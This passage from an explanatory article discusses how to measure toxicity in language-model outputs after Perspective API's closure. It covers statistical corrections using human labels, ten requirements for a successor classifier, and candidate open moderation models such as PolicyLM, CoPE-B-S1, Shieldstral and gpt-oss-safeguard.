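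The method fails if the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from different sources. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) says the method needs some labels from the population under study. If the labels came from model A and the method put full weight on the classifier, it would estimate model B's toxicity rate at about 6%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to some cases where the two samples differ, and notes that earlier versions had no general solution to this problem.

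Some extensions let a researcher label certain kinds of text more often than others, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that every kind must have a real chance of being labelled. If annotators skip posts in a dialect they can't read, the calculation can't reliably correct the classifier's errors on that dialect. Most of the theory also assumes that texts are independent, but 25 continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole prompts when calculating the margin of error.

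More labels won't fix a bias in the labels, because the method treats human judgements as the truth. If raters mistake harmless AAE for abuse, the method will precisely estimate a toxicity rate that includes those mistakes. Calculating the result separately for different groups of raters would at least show whether the ranking depends on who judged the text.

### Ten requirements for a successor to Perspective

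Individual researchers can't solve all of these problems, because they depend on shared tools. Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a successor from Perspective's failures:

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a fixed version that papers can cite |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that definition stops applying |
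| Contextuality | Accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation |
| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test and report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Stay free of any one company, and never both label training data and grade the resulting models |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and annotation rules to inspection |
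| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the findings and repairs |
| Sustainability | Draw funding from several institutions |

Taking context into account is harder for training data than for social media, because the developer usually has only the text. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a toxicity tool should report when context is missing instead of scoring the text as if it didn't matter. But a corpus filter must still keep or drop each page, even when the tool reports that context is missing.

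Reproducibility also conflicts with keeping a toxicity measure up to date, since people invent new slurs and coded insults. A successor would need to keep old versions available, release new ones, and score the same texts with both so that researchers can distinguish changes in the tool from changes in the models.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its 13 categories are fixed, and the company can change the model behind its "latest" label. Guardrail models fall short on reproducibility because their prompts are poorly tracked.

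That last problem is fairly easy to solve. A researcher who saves a copy of an open model and publishes the exact prompt can repeat the measurement years later. Validity is harder to establish because researchers have to collect evidence for each definition of toxicity and each kind of text.

The archive of Perspective scores helps connect old results with new ones. Hartmann and colleagues scored its 5.9 million texts between May and August 2026 on all six of Perspective's main attributes. They published the scores and record identifiers but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. They labelled each score with the time of the query instead of a version number.

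A researcher could run a new classifier on the same texts to find which of its scores correspond to a given Perspective score. That conversion might not hold for web pages or the output of new models, since Civil Comments alone makes up about a third of the archive.

### Possible replacements

Jigsaw names no successor to Perspective and mentions only "various tools" inspired by it in the closing notice. Several new open models could perform some of Perspective's functions. Many are available through ROOST, a non-profit that develops and distributes open-source safety tools, but ROOST did not present any of them as Perspective's replacement in its announcements up to mid-November 2026.

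PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, comes closest in form. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) says the model takes a policy written by the user and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. It is fast enough for live chat. Perspective's scores have the same range, but PolicyLM's depend on the policy, so a PolicyLM score means little unless the researcher also publishes the policy.

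CoPE-B-S1, released on 22 October 2026, also follows a written policy and can answer many questions about a text at once. It scores 0.766 on the developer's own benchmark for following policies, up from the previous model's 0.634. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) acknowledges that no calibration suits every platform, because each has a different mix of content. It also says that when a model answers several questions together, one answer can influence another. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to reduce this effect and advises users to rerun uncertain cases separately. Researchers should therefore publish every question they asked, even if they report the answer to only one.

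According to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral built its open classifier Shieldstral both to screen fine-tuning data and to moderate language model outputs. A developer who used it for both and then reported its scores as evidence of safety would repeat the circular evaluation that Perspective made common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, a larger open model, for nuanced subjects where good explanations matter more than speed. That makes it better suited to grading a sample than to filtering a corpus.

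Models that follow written policies make it much easier to test several definitions of toxicity. A researcher can score the same outputs under one policy that counts swearing and another that doesn't, and see whether the ranking of two mixtures changes. But the same model applies every policy, and it may misread AAE under all of them. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) describes a workshop where participants would run the same rules and cases through several open models and examine the disagreements. With three to five examples per participant, the workshop could reveal failures but couldn't measure how common they are.

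Classifiers trained for toxicity may still be the better choice for some tasks. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2026), which presents a dataset with about 300,000 annotations, fine-tuned classifiers outperformed large language models at detecting toxicity, identifying the targeted group and finding the toxic words. Reasoning models did not reliably do better.

### Cost, privacy and the case for a common yardstick

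A developer who compares dozens of mixtures can't collect thousands of labels for each. Classifiers could be used to eliminate the clearly worse mixtures, and people could then label outputs from models trained on the remaining two or three. This is riskier when the mixtures differ in dialect or language, because the classifier may eliminate the wrong ones. Large differences in toxicity take fewer labels to measure. If two models produce toxic outputs 8% and 2% of the time, about 400 labelled outputs from each are enough to estimate the gap to within three percentage points.

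More human labelling also means more people read abuse. Wallach and colleagues list burnout, unfair pay and distress among the consequences researchers should consider when judging a measurement. Random sampling limits the exposure, since 2,600 outputs from model A would include only about 100 toxic ones. Combining labels with automatic scores reduces it further, but labellers would still need fair pay and proper support.

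Privacy is a more serious obstacle for a shared service than for a comparison between models. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information about speakers, targets and annotators would create more personal data about people who could be harmed if it were exposed. In a comparison between models, the output has no human author to protect, and researchers can describe their raters in aggregate without publishing individual records.

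If every laboratory writes its own policy, nobody can compare their results. Perspective never fully solved this problem, because Jigsaw kept retraining it. A fixed open model with one published policy would do better, if researchers reported its scores alongside measures suited to their own purposes. Developers would also have to avoid filtering their training data with the model, which would be hard to enforce because anyone could download it.
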